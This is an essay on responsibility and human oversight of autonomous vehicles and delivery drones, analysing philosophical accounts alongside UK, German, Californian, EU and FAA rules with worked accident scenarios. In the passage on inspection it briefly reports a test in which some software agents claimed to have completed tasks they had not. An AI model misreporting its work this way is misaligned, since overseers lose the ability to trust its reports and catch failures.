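The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to answerability without fault because, he argues, people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to respond to. Kiener replies that the earlier chance to take precautions counts as such an opportunity, even if the supervisor could not have foreseen the particular harm. The supervisor may then justify what she did, offer an excuse, show that the machine did not cause the harm or that the harm fell outside her role, or apologise. She is open to blame only if she has no adequate justification or excuse.

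The reply works well for familiar types of harm. A drone company knows that drones can hit people, so it had the chance to take precautions even if nobody could have predicted this gust. The reply is less convincing for a type of harm nobody had imagined, because it is hard to say what precautions anyone could have taken. Strict answerability therefore depends heavily on how broadly we describe the harms a role covers.

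Baum and colleagues sort failures by the stage at which they occur, which helps to identify who should answer. Applied to the drone fleet, their scheme looks like this:

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification: the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The company limits average wind but forgets gusts | The company |
| Translation: the technology cannot take up the agenda properly | The software reduces "keep clear of people" to a fixed distance from the front door | The manufacturer |
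| Compliance: the machine does not follow the agenda in use | A drone descends in wind above its limit | The manufacturer |
| Inspection: nobody properly compares the record with the agenda | Near misses sit unread in the log for a month | The company, or the manufacturer if the log was unreadable |

Inspection also needs evidence from outside the machine. Baum and colleagues cite a test of live software agents, some of which reported that they had completed tasks when they had not. A drone company that relied on each drone's own report of a safe landing could similarly record unsafe landings as safe.

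Their account covers a single person supervising one or more agents. They explicitly set aside cases with several supervisors and cases where the supervisor is an institution. This is a serious limit for vehicles and weapons, because car fleets, drone companies and armies are institutions. To use the account, they would first have to divide its duties among named people, and the account does not explain how to do that.

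### Regulating the combined system

The lawyers Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Humans in the Loop*. They argue that a rule that adds a person to a machine's work creates a new hybrid system, with problems of its own that need their own regulation. They criticise what they call the MABA-MABA approach, named after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator with such a list may assume that putting a person beside a machine will combine the strengths of both.

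For example, a driver who steers a car herself has to pay attention to the road, but she does not have to if software does all the driving. If the law requires her to supervise the software and take over within seconds, she has a task that is part of neither arrangement. Testing the driver and the software separately would not show whether she can do it.

Crootof and colleagues therefore ask regulators to decide what job the person in the loop should do, and then to regulate the system so that she can do it. A person who is there to catch errors needs information that the software lacks and time to use it, while one who must explain a decision to the person it affects needs a record that she can understand. If nobody can say what her job is, she may be there only to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues look to the law on railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices for models of such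 regulation, according to *Humans in the Loop*, The Living Library's summary of the article.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a related argument from computer science. It classifies how human-in-the-loop arrangements can fail, and finds that the causes are often outside the human's control. It also criticises UK and EU law for focusing on certain arrangements that may not achieve their aims, and warns against making the human a scapegoat.

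In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it can make faulty systems look legitimate. He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight will work. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could go ahead. Green writes about governments, but the same burden of proof would suit a drone company, which would have to show before flying that one employee can watch twenty drones.

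Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. This list of abilities does not require a person to approve each act. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14, and match their three technical requirements to its list of abilities.

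These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Even then, Article 14 will not directly govern the three cases considered here. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. For road vehicles and civil aircraft, including drones, it mainly requires the European Commission to take the oversight requirements into account when writing the rules for those products.

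### Objections to the supervisory model

Annett and Giordano's worry that responsibility spreads too thinly is part of what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which each person can also blame the others. Baum and colleagues reply that responsibility is "not a pie", meaning that one person's share does not shrink when another person is also responsible. The drone company and the manufacturer may therefore each owe the pedestrian a full answer. Baum and colleagues regard the order in which people should answer as a practical question.

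That seems right but incomplete, because some harms come from several choices that each look reasonable. Suppose an engineer sets a generous wind limit because she expects an early alarm. The alarm's designer tolerates a delay because he expects an attentive employee. The manager gives the employee twenty drones because the limit and the alarm seem to leave a wide margin. Each relied on the others, and nobody had the job of checking how the parts fitted together. Tracing suggests giving one named person that job and the power to ground the fleet. Veluwenkamp adds that people may be responsible without anyone being able to identify them, so the company also needs to record who made each decision.

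Luck raises a separate difficulty. Suppose two companies have identical wind limits and staffing, and a gust causes an injury in only one company's town. Their supervision was equally good or bad, but only one of them will face an angry family. Baum and colleagues accept that their approach shifts the role of luck without removing it, since a supervisor may be lucky or unlucky in whether her rules cover what occurs. They reply that the duty to answer does not depend on the outcome. The supervisory model also helps here because an inspector can criticise the wind limit of the company that has had no accident before anyone there is hurt. After an accident, investigators have to be careful to judge a limit by what the company could have known when it set it.

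Supervision can also be a pretence. A company may have written rules, full logs and monthly meetings that do not affect how its drones fly. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and say that their requirements make it easier to detect but do not prevent it. Approval has the same weakness, as Green's second criticism shows. One practical test, suggested by the idea of tracking, is to change a rule and see whether the fleet behaves differently. Another is to ask when an inspection last led to a new limit. If no inspection ever has, either the original rules were very good or nobody is really inspecting.

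The hardest objection to answer is that the company that builds a system may get to decide what counts as adequate. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe carmakers who know the limits of their software and of human drivers, but use terms and conditions to shift responsibility to drivers, who accept it while overestimating what the car can do. The carmaker can then say that its system is adequate as long as drivers do what they agreed to.

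If Veluwenkamp is right, the relevant reasons do not depend on what the company wants, but people can agree on that and still disagree about what the wind limit should be. Baum and colleagues say that those affected must be able to challenge the rules, but admit that this takes legal standing and resources that their framework does not provide. The public approval Green proposes would take the final decision away from the builder. Reviewers would still need access to the underlying data and the ability to run their own tests, so that they do not have to rely solely on the builder's results.

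### Conditions for adequate supervision

These arguments can be combined into a list of conditions for judging a fleet of cars, a drone company or a military unit. Only testing can provide the numbers, such as how many drones one person can watch.

1. The system responds to the facts and reasons that matter, including in situations unlike its tests. This is the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.
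2. At least one named person understands what the system can do and knows that she may have to answer for it. This is their tracing condition.
3. The people who use the system can check in advance that it will let them do their duty, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require.
4. The system serves the general aims of the people it affects as well as getting single manoeuvres right, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue. Following Veluwenkamp, those aims must rest on good reasons, and the operator's wishes are not enough.
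5. Rules set in advance say what the machine may do and when it must hand over to a person. This condition and the next come from Baum and colleagues.
6. Someone regularly compares the records with the rules, looks for patterns across many acts, and can change the rules promptly.
7. Each person in the system has a defined role, and the system is designed so that she can perform it, as Crootof and colleagues propose.
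8. Before the system goes into use, its operator shows evidence that the human oversight works, and people outside the organisation review and approve the case. This adapts Green's proposal for government agencies.
9. People whom the system may harm can demand an explanation, and have the standing and resources to do so. Baum and colleagues treat this as something that institutions must provide.
10. If people cannot oversee the system properly, its operator does not use it, which is also Baum and colleagues' conclusion.

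## Road traffic law and the move from driver to company

Road traffic law has traditionally relied on a person being in command of each vehicle. Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. A fleet of driverless taxis has no such person, so a government that wants to allow one has to decide who takes on the driver's duties. Britain, Germany and California have given most of these duties to companies, although British and German law still leave some to individuals.

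An amendment to the Convention, Article 34 bis, allows this without abolishing the requirement for a driver. A vehicle now meets that requirement while it is using an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. The British foreign ministry (FCDO) presented the full text to Parliament in *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021). The proposal defines an automated driving system as one that does all the real-time work of driving, including steering, watching the road, responding to other traffic and planning manoeuvres, while people still choose the destination.

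Eight governments, including those of France, Sweden and Russia, proposed the article to increase legal certainty, according to their paper for the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2020). It took effect on 14 July 2022 (Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty register, *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, 2021). The article applies only in countries whose own rules the vehicle meets, which limits that certainty across borders. It also leaves each country to decide who pays the fine when the system runs a red light.

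### Roles under the British Act

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides the driver's responsibilities among a company, the person in the driving seat and, if that seat is empty, an operator. A vehicle must first pass the "self-driving test", which requires it to be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally in stated places and conditions. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, so a car that needs a human on the loop fails the test.

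Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*, a law firm's guide, gives the manufacturer as the typical example. The company has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and its name goes on a public register. If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the government can order the company to prevent a repeat, compensate road users or pay a penalty. The government can also restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, even after a single infraction.

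The Act defines a traffic infraction as anything that would be an offence, or would incur a penalty charge, if an individual were in control. When officials apply this definition, they must assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. They can therefore penalise the company without finding anyone who knew about the conduct or intended it. Matthias and Sparrow could accept this and still say that nobody deserves blame, since the Act only ensures that someone answers for the infraction.

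Individuals can go to prison if a company gives the government false safety information or withholds safety information. The rules may require the company to nominate a person, with her consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits this offence, she is also guilty unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. So is a senior manager who consents to the offence or connives in it. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

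This comes close to meeting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because a particular person knows that she may have to answer. But she is responsible for information, and the Act does not require her to understand the driving software or give her the power to take the fleet off the road. A company could comply by nominating a compliance officer who passes on what the engineers tell her.

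The person in the driving seat is the user-in-charge if the car is driving itself and she could take control. She commits no offence through the way the car drives, including its speed, its signals and whether it stops at red lights. The law still treats her as the driver for other purposes, so her immunity does not cover being drunk or unlicensed. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or a car she has deliberately tampered with so that it drives itself outside its authorised limits. She commits a separate offence if she switches the system on when a careful user would have seen that the car was in a dangerous state.

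If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, and must pass the same tests of reputation, finances and competence. The Act leaves it to licensing rules to set how many vehicles one employee may oversee. Using a vehicle with no person in control is a crime unless it has both an authorised system and a licensed operator, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

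### The careful and competent standard

British law already holds drivers to the standard of a careful and competent driver, usually after something has gone wrong. The Act applies the same standard to driving systems before they are approved. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use must improve road safety overall. A system can pass if its risk of breaking traffic rules is "acceptably low", so a fleet that runs one red light in ten million could keep its approval, although the company might still face a penalty for that violation.

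In the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government consulted on ten draft principles to explain the standard. They describe behaviours such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and obeying emergency services. The department considers the standard higher than average driving, because the average includes distracted and drunk drivers. Any comparison must be with unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding human drivers in similar places and conditions. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one.

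The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early deployments will be too small to show whether a company has met one. This is a fair concern for serious collisions, which are rare, but without a target, approval depends mostly on tests of behaviour, which can miss faults that appear once in a million miles. Annual monitoring of the fleet is supposed to find such faults, but only after the cars are on public roads.

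### How far Britain has got

Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect, so nobody in Britain has yet had a user-in-charge's immunity. The minister Simon Lightwood said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the statement would go to Parliament in 2027. The full framework should follow by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), a summary of a letter to the Transport Committee.

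Permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, when that part of the Act came into force. But when Uber and the British AI company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, they used the older minicab licensing system. No company had then completed even the first stage of the new permit process in London. As Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, the minicab system requires a licensed driver who stays ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout the journey. London's first "autonomous" taxi service therefore runs under the personal model, with a professional driver in the position of a level 2 driver.

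### Germany and California

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The law requires a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person. She doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, but she must be able to switch off its driving system remotely and approve certain manoeuvres. For example, if a delivery van has blocked a lane and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle proposes the manoeuvre and waits for her decision.

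The German law requires human approval for a small class of unusual acts, which is an escalation trigger of the kind Baum and colleagues describe. The vehicle can wait safely while the supervisor considers each one. The vehicle's registered keeper, often a company, must maintain it and make sure that someone carries out the supervisor's duties, while the manufacturer must assess the risks and show that the system is secure. In Britain the operator can be a company, and the Act itself doesn't require an individual to approve any manoeuvre. The German rule makes it easier to identify a person who made a particular decision. It could also make the supervisor a convenient person to blame for faulty software, so it matters that her duties depend on what the vehicle shows her.

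The United States is not a party to the 1968 Convention, and California regulates driverless cars through permits for manufacturers. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, described in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Since 1 July, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026), the company must send the notice to the department within 72 hours (24 in some cases) or risk its permit. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department then investigates and decides what the company has to fix. If the company can't fix it, the department can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit.

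The rules also allow the department to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions. On 11 November 2026 it banned Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from running driverless cars on the state's freeways (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Three of Waymo's cars had entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo can still use surface streets, and the ban lasts until it shows that its cars deal safely with construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

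Penalising the three cars separately would have achieved little, since every car in the fleet runs the same kind of software. The ban changed the operating limits for the whole fleet. The department also said that the November incidents happened after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. The regulator could identify the responsible company immediately, but neither the regulator nor Waymo had established that the first correction worked.

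### The UN regulation and safety cases

Carmakers also face common technical rules. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses and lorries. The Department for Transport expected it to come into force in early 2027. A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

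The regulation requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the driving system. Auditors must examine these procedures (UN News, 2026). The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in service and report on how they perform. This makes infrastructural command part of vehicle approval, since an assessor examines how the company makes decisions as well as the car.

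The manufacturer also has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk. It consists of claims, arguments that support them, and evidence. One small part of a safety case for a driverless taxi might look like this:

- Claim: the taxi stops at red lights throughout its operating area.
- Argument: its cameras recognise the lights, and its map shows where to expect them, so it slows down if it expects a light but cannot see one.
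- Evidence: results from simulations, test tracks and public roads, with proof that the simulator reproduces low sun and heavy rain realistically.

An assessor could accept all the evidence and still reject the claim, because temporary lights at roadworks are not on the map. The company would have to add another safeguard or exclude roads with temporary lights from the operating area.

Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits a vehicle that will meet situations nobody thought to test. But the company then supplies most of the safety argument for its own product, which again raises the worry that the builder decides what counts as adequate. Much depends on whether the assessor has enough skill and time to notice what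 the safety case omits, such as temporary traffic lights.

### One red light, three cars

Suppose a car runs a red light in Leeds and breaks a cyclist's leg once the British Act is fully in force. The Act does not use SAE's numbered levels, but its user-in-charge systems roughly correspond to level 3 and its no-user-in-charge systems to level 4.

At level 2, the driver has to watch the road, so the law does not treat the car as driving itself. She is responsible for running the light, which usually carries a £100 fixed penalty and three points on her licence, and she could face a more serious charge because of the injury. The cyclist can sue her, and her insurer pays. The manufacturer has no self-driving authorisation to lose.

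At level 3, responsibility depends partly on timing. Suppose the car approaches roadworks and tells the man in the driving seat to take over within ten seconds. The Act calls this a transition demand and leaves the length of the period to regulations. If the car runs a red light after six seconds, while he is still putting down his phone, he is immune and the self-driving entity is responsible for the infraction. If he takes the wheel after eight seconds, when the car is already crossing the stop line, he is still immune for what the car caused, unless his own driving falls below that of a careful and competent driver.

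His immunity ends after ten seconds if he has not taken over. But the Act also requires the car to deal safely with a person who fails to respond, and he is immune again if his alleged offence results from a breach of that requirement. A car that runs a red light instead of stopping has probably breached that requirement. He has to produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. He might still be liable if the car stopped safely but in a place where stopping is illegal.

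At level 4, with nobody in the driving seat, the self-driving entity normally faces the penalty for a traffic infraction. If the operator's breach of its licensing rules wholly caused the infraction, the operator is penalised instead. A passenger in the back is not responsible for the driving.

| Car | Who pays the penalty | Whom the cyclist claims from | Who can lose a licence or authorisation |
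| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2 | The driver | The driver, whose insurer pays | The driver |
| Level 3, during the ten seconds | The self-driving entity | The car's insurer | The self-driving entity |
| Level 3, after ten seconds with no response | The self-driving entity, and the user if the car dealt safely with his failure to respond | The car's insurer | The self-driving entity, and possibly the user |
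| Level 4 | The self-driving entity, or the operator if its failure was the whole cause | The car's insurer | The self-driving entity or the operator |

The insurer pays in the self-driving cases because of an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The cyclist has to prove that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless. In *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), the London law firm Anthony Gold doubts that this applies to taxis with safety drivers, since the 2018 Act covers only vehicles that nobody needs to monitor. Someone hit by one of the London taxis today may therefore have to prove negligence, as in the level 2 case.

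### The objection to takeover duties

A critic can object that a takeover duty keeps personal responsibility with the people least able to fulfil it. The law allows the driver of a level 3 car to stop watching the road, but requires them to take over in the few seconds when the software has reached its limits. They have to understand a road they have not been looking at, and experiments have measured how long this takes. Misunderstanding what the technology can do may make the problem worse. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, warns that people mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and pay less attention to the road.

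The British legislators' reply is in the rules on transition demands. The government must set requirements, as far as reasonably practicable, so that:

- anyone who may legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including disabled people;
- the period is long enough to prepare and take control;
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime;
- a further alert marks the end of the period;
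- the car copes safely if nobody takes over.

The last requirement is the strongest part of the reply because it means safety should not depend on the man's response. It also gives the company a reason to build a car that can stop by itself, since the company faces sanctions otherwise. Technical rules can also help. The UN's earlier regulation on level 3 lane-keeping requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, and to keep a data record, as explained in Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st int'l regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles*.

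This is a good answer in principle for criminal liability at level 3, but no regulation has yet fixed how long the handover period must be, and the draft safety principles leave the handover to other parts of the framework. The user also has to prove that he was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the period had not ended. He can hardly do this without the car's data, which the company holds. Germany's level 3 rules are stricter on the person, who must take over when the car signals him to and also when he should realise from obvious circumstances that the system can no longer drive, even without a warning.

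The reply does not help the level 2 driver, who has no immunity or transition period. She must notice a failure herself while the car does most of the driving. Legislators can truthfully say that she agreed to keep watching and that the car is only assisting her, but this does not make the task easier. Legislators who took the objection seriously would also place duties on the maker of the level 2 system, such as checking that drivers can supervise it.

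### Product liability

Product liability already puts some pressure on that manufacturer. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. In Britain, an insurer that has paid the cyclist under the 2018 Act can also try to recover the money from whoever was responsible for the accident, possibly the manufacturer.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It does not apply in Great Britain. The directive treats software as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider whether it can keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but it cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, updates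 or a lack of safety updates, where these are under its control.

These provisions partly answer Matthias's worry about machines that change after delivery. As long as the carmaker controls the updates, it stays liable for defects that they introduce or fail to correct. But it has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may limit this defence. The cyclist may therefore have no product claim for the failures that trouble philosophers most, those that nobody could have foreseen.

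Proving a defect in a neural network is difficult and expensive. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, which might well include a car driving itself through a clearly visible red light. The company can rebut the presumption.

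Under the directive, if a defect and a driver's inattention together injure the cyclist, the carmaker remains fully liable to her and can then seek a contribution from the driver under national law. This is close to the view of Baum and colleagues that one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. At level 2, a carmaker could therefore owe full compensation even though the driver was not watching, if the cyclist can show that the system was defective. The carmaker will probably answer that it sold an assistance system and told drivers to watch the road, and the court will have to decide how much safety the public was entitled to expect from the system.

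## Civil drone rules and the move from pilot to operating company

Britain moved most of a driver's duties to companies in a single Act. American drone law is making a similar change in two stages, and only the first was in force on 3 December 2026. Part 107 of the federal aviation rules, which has applied to small commercial drones since 2016, puts one certificated pilot in charge of each flight. The proposed Part 108 would let companies fly drones beyond anyone's sight without such a pilot and make the companies and their managers responsible for how they run their fleets. European rules keep the pilot and add many duties for the company.

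### One pilot and one drone

Every flight under Part 107 must have a remote pilot in command, who needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and can get one by passing a written test. Under *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), the pilot is "directly responsible for and is the final authority as to the operation" of the drone. She must also make sure the drone won't be an undue hazard to people or other aircraft if she loses control of it.

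Other sections of Part 107 keep that responsibility within what one person can manage (eCFR, *14 CFR Part 107 Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2022). The drone must stay close enough to see and give way to every other aircraft. Section 107.35 bars anyone from acting as pilot in command of "more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time" (Rupprecht Law, *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*).

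The pilot is personally in command, but she is on the loop rather than in it, because the drone may follow a programmed route without her approving each turn. A legal review from the National Academies explains that she must be able to take direct command even of an autonomous flight to avoid a collision. Her job is much easier than that of the employee watching twenty delivery drones, because she has one drone in view and the legal authority to land it, whatever her employer prefers.

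A company can ask the FAA to waive the line-of-sight rule or the limit of one drone per pilot. But the FAA cannot waive the line-of-sight rule for a company that carries other people's goods for payment, so delivery companies have mostly used Part 135, the rules for small airlines, according to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). Industry bodies dislike both routes. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, AUVSI, the main drone trade association, complains of a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" that has limited the size of operations. ("BVLOS" means beyond visual line of sight.) Even so, the American company Zipline had made more than a million commercial deliveries on four continents by April 2024, some of them under FAA waivers and test programmes, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*.

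### What Part 108 would change

The proposal grew out of a 2022 report by an FAA advisory committee, according to NBAA's *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025). The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration published it in the Federal Register on 7 August 2025 (FAA and TSA, 2025), after the FAA had missed the September 2024 deadline set by Congress. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from publication, until 7 December 2026, to issue a final rule. On 3 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Its details may therefore still change.

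Under the proposal, the organisation that flies the drones needs one of two forms of permission. FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes permits, which the agency could issue quickly, for lower-risk work such as delivery, surveying and crop spraying. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) has a table of the permits' limits on weight, fleet size and the density of the population below. For example, a delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds (25 kg).

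Companies with larger, faster or more numerous aircraft would need a certificate. The FAA would examine their plans more thoroughly and inspect them more often. These companies would also need a training programme and a safety management system, which the new UN regulation also requires of carmakers.

Two people in the company take over the pilot's duties. One is the operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety and security. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the proposed wording, which makes her "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation of all unmanned aircraft". *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a lawyer's white paper (Nilsson, 2025), locates her duties in § 108.305. The phrase comes almost unchanged from § 107.19, where it gave the pilot final authority over one drone that she could see. The supervisor has that authority over a fleet that she may never look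 at.

Under the proposal, the flight coordinator has "tactical oversight" of the aircraft in the air and may oversee several at once. The proposal sets no industry-wide ratio, so the limit depends on the system she uses and the work it is doing. This is sensible because a drone that avoids other aircraft by itself needs less attention than one that only sounds an alarm. But the limit is only as reliable as the trials used to set it, and experiments on supervisors show how quickly extra machines use up a person's attention.

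Naming a supervisor partly meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. Unlike the nominated person in the British Act, she has authority over the fleet. But the condition also requires her to understand what the drones can do. Under the proposal, the company decides whether her training, experience or expertise is enough, so it could appoint someone who knows logistics well but very little about the avoidance software.

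### Whether the coordinator should have a licence

Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need an airman certificate, the FAA's term for an individual's licence. AIN's *NBAA* (2025), an early report, said the rule would add a new rating to the existing pilot's certificate. But the FAA's explanation, quoted by DroneXL, rejects certification because it "is not consistent with the envisioned UAS and operation". The agency expects most flights to be autonomous, with little or no involvement from the person supervising them.

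The company trains its staff for their particular roles and retrains them regularly, which takes the place of the licence. Autonomy Global's *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule* contrasts this approach with individual licensing, and Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes the change as a move from individual certification to organisational accountability. Unlike a national exam, company training can cover the specific screen a coordinator will use.

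The FAA's reason for dropping the licence is weaker than it first appears, because the Part 107 exam doesn't test the flying skills that a coordinator will never use. It is a written test on matters such as airspace, weather and emergencies, all of which she needs to know about. Pilot Institute, which sells drone training, compares her role to that of a traditional pilot in command. If that is right, she needs an independent check on her competence about as much as the pilot did. If the FAA is right that she will have little to do, nobody should blame her as they would a pilot when a drone hits something.

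A licence also gives its holder some independence. A Part 107 pilot who thinks the weather is too bad can refuse to fly, since the law makes her the final authority, and she can take her certificate to another employer. Under Part 108, the coordinator's supervisor has the final say. A licence can also suit someone who never touches the controls. At large American airlines, a licensed dispatcher on the ground shares responsibility with the captain for planning and releasing each flight. Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, by a former dispatcher, calls for a higher standard of accountability for the people who make operational decisions under Part 108. Licensing supervisors could meet that request fairly cheaply, since there are far fewer of them than coordinators and they have more influence on safety.

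### The European division of duties

The European Union's main drone regulation, Implementing Regulation 2019/947, has applied since the end of 2020. It separates the operator of an unmanned aircraft system (UAS), usually a company, from the remote pilot, who is always a person. Simple flights within the pilot's sight need no prior approval. Flights beyond the pilot's sight normally fall into a "specific" category, for which the company must assess the risks and, unless a standard scenario covers the flight, get authorisation from the national aviation authority.

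In this category the company writes the procedures, makes sure staff are competent, keeps records and chooses a remote pilot for each flight. The pilot checks the drone and its surroundings beforehand. During the flight, she must stay within the authorised limits, avoid any risk of collision with a crewed aircraft, and end the flight if continuing could endanger anyone. Under EU law, she counts as the pilot even when the drone flies automatically, as long as she monitors its course and can change it at any time.

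The regulation also covers flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. It calls only these flights autonomous, a much narrower meaning than the usual one. The company doesn't have to name a pilot for such a flight, but its procedures must assign each of the pilot's duties to someone. This requirement directly addresses the problem of many hands. Part 108 needs a similar clause unless its two posts cover every duty, which their titles alone don't guarantee.

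An organisation can go further and apply for a light UAS operator certificate. To get one, it needs a safety management system and an accountable manager with the authority to make sure everyone follows the rules. The aviation authority can then let the company authorise its own operations, within a scope the authority sets. For example, a company with the right privileges that wants to start surveying a railway at night can assess the risk and approve the flights itself, keeping the file for inspectors. Without the certificate, it would have to send its risk assessment to the authority and wait for approval.

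This is a very pure form of infrastructural command, because the regulator approves how the company makes decisions and leaves the decisions to the company. It is efficient for a company that flies many kinds of mission, but it gives up much of the outside review that Green wanted. An authority that reads the file a year later can withdraw the privileges, but the flights will already have taken place.

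### A near miss over farmland

Suppose a company is surveying farmland with drones at 250 feet, well out of its staff's sight. A light aircraft is spraying a field nearby and broadcasting its position. The control room gets a warning 50 seconds before the aircraft would meet one of the drones. The aircraft is flying at 60 metres per second and is still three kilometres away. The woman at the screen reacts after 45 seconds, and the drone passes 40 metres in front of the aircraft.

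She was slow because she was watching twelve drones. The approved limit was six, but her supervisor had added the six of a colleague who was ill. The company's logs also show three late responses in the previous month, which nobody had looked into. Suppose that under Part 107 the company has waivers for flying out of sight and for six drones per pilot, and that under Part 108 it has a certificate.

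| | Part 107, with waivers | Proposed Part 108 | EU rules, with a light certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman at the screen | As pilot, she failed to give way and flew more drones than the waiver allowed | As coordinator, she failed in her oversight of the flight | As remote pilot, she failed to avoid a collision risk and exceeded the approved limits |
| Supervisor | Part 107 has no such post | She assigned too many drones, and she answers for the safety of the fleet | There is no exact equivalent, but the accountable manager must see that staff follow the rules |
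| Company | It authorised flights outside its waiver | Its drone failed to give way, it overloaded the coordinator, and its safety system missed the late responses | It broke its own staffing limit, and its safety system missed the late responses |

Under Part 107, most of the breaches are the pilot's. Her supervisor's decision to give her twelve drones doesn't excuse her, because she was the final authority and should have refused the extra six. The company also bears some responsibility, because federal aviation rules define operating an aircraft to include causing or authorising its use. Still, Part 107 gives an investigator little reason to ask who decided to manage without a replacement, or why nobody read the logs.

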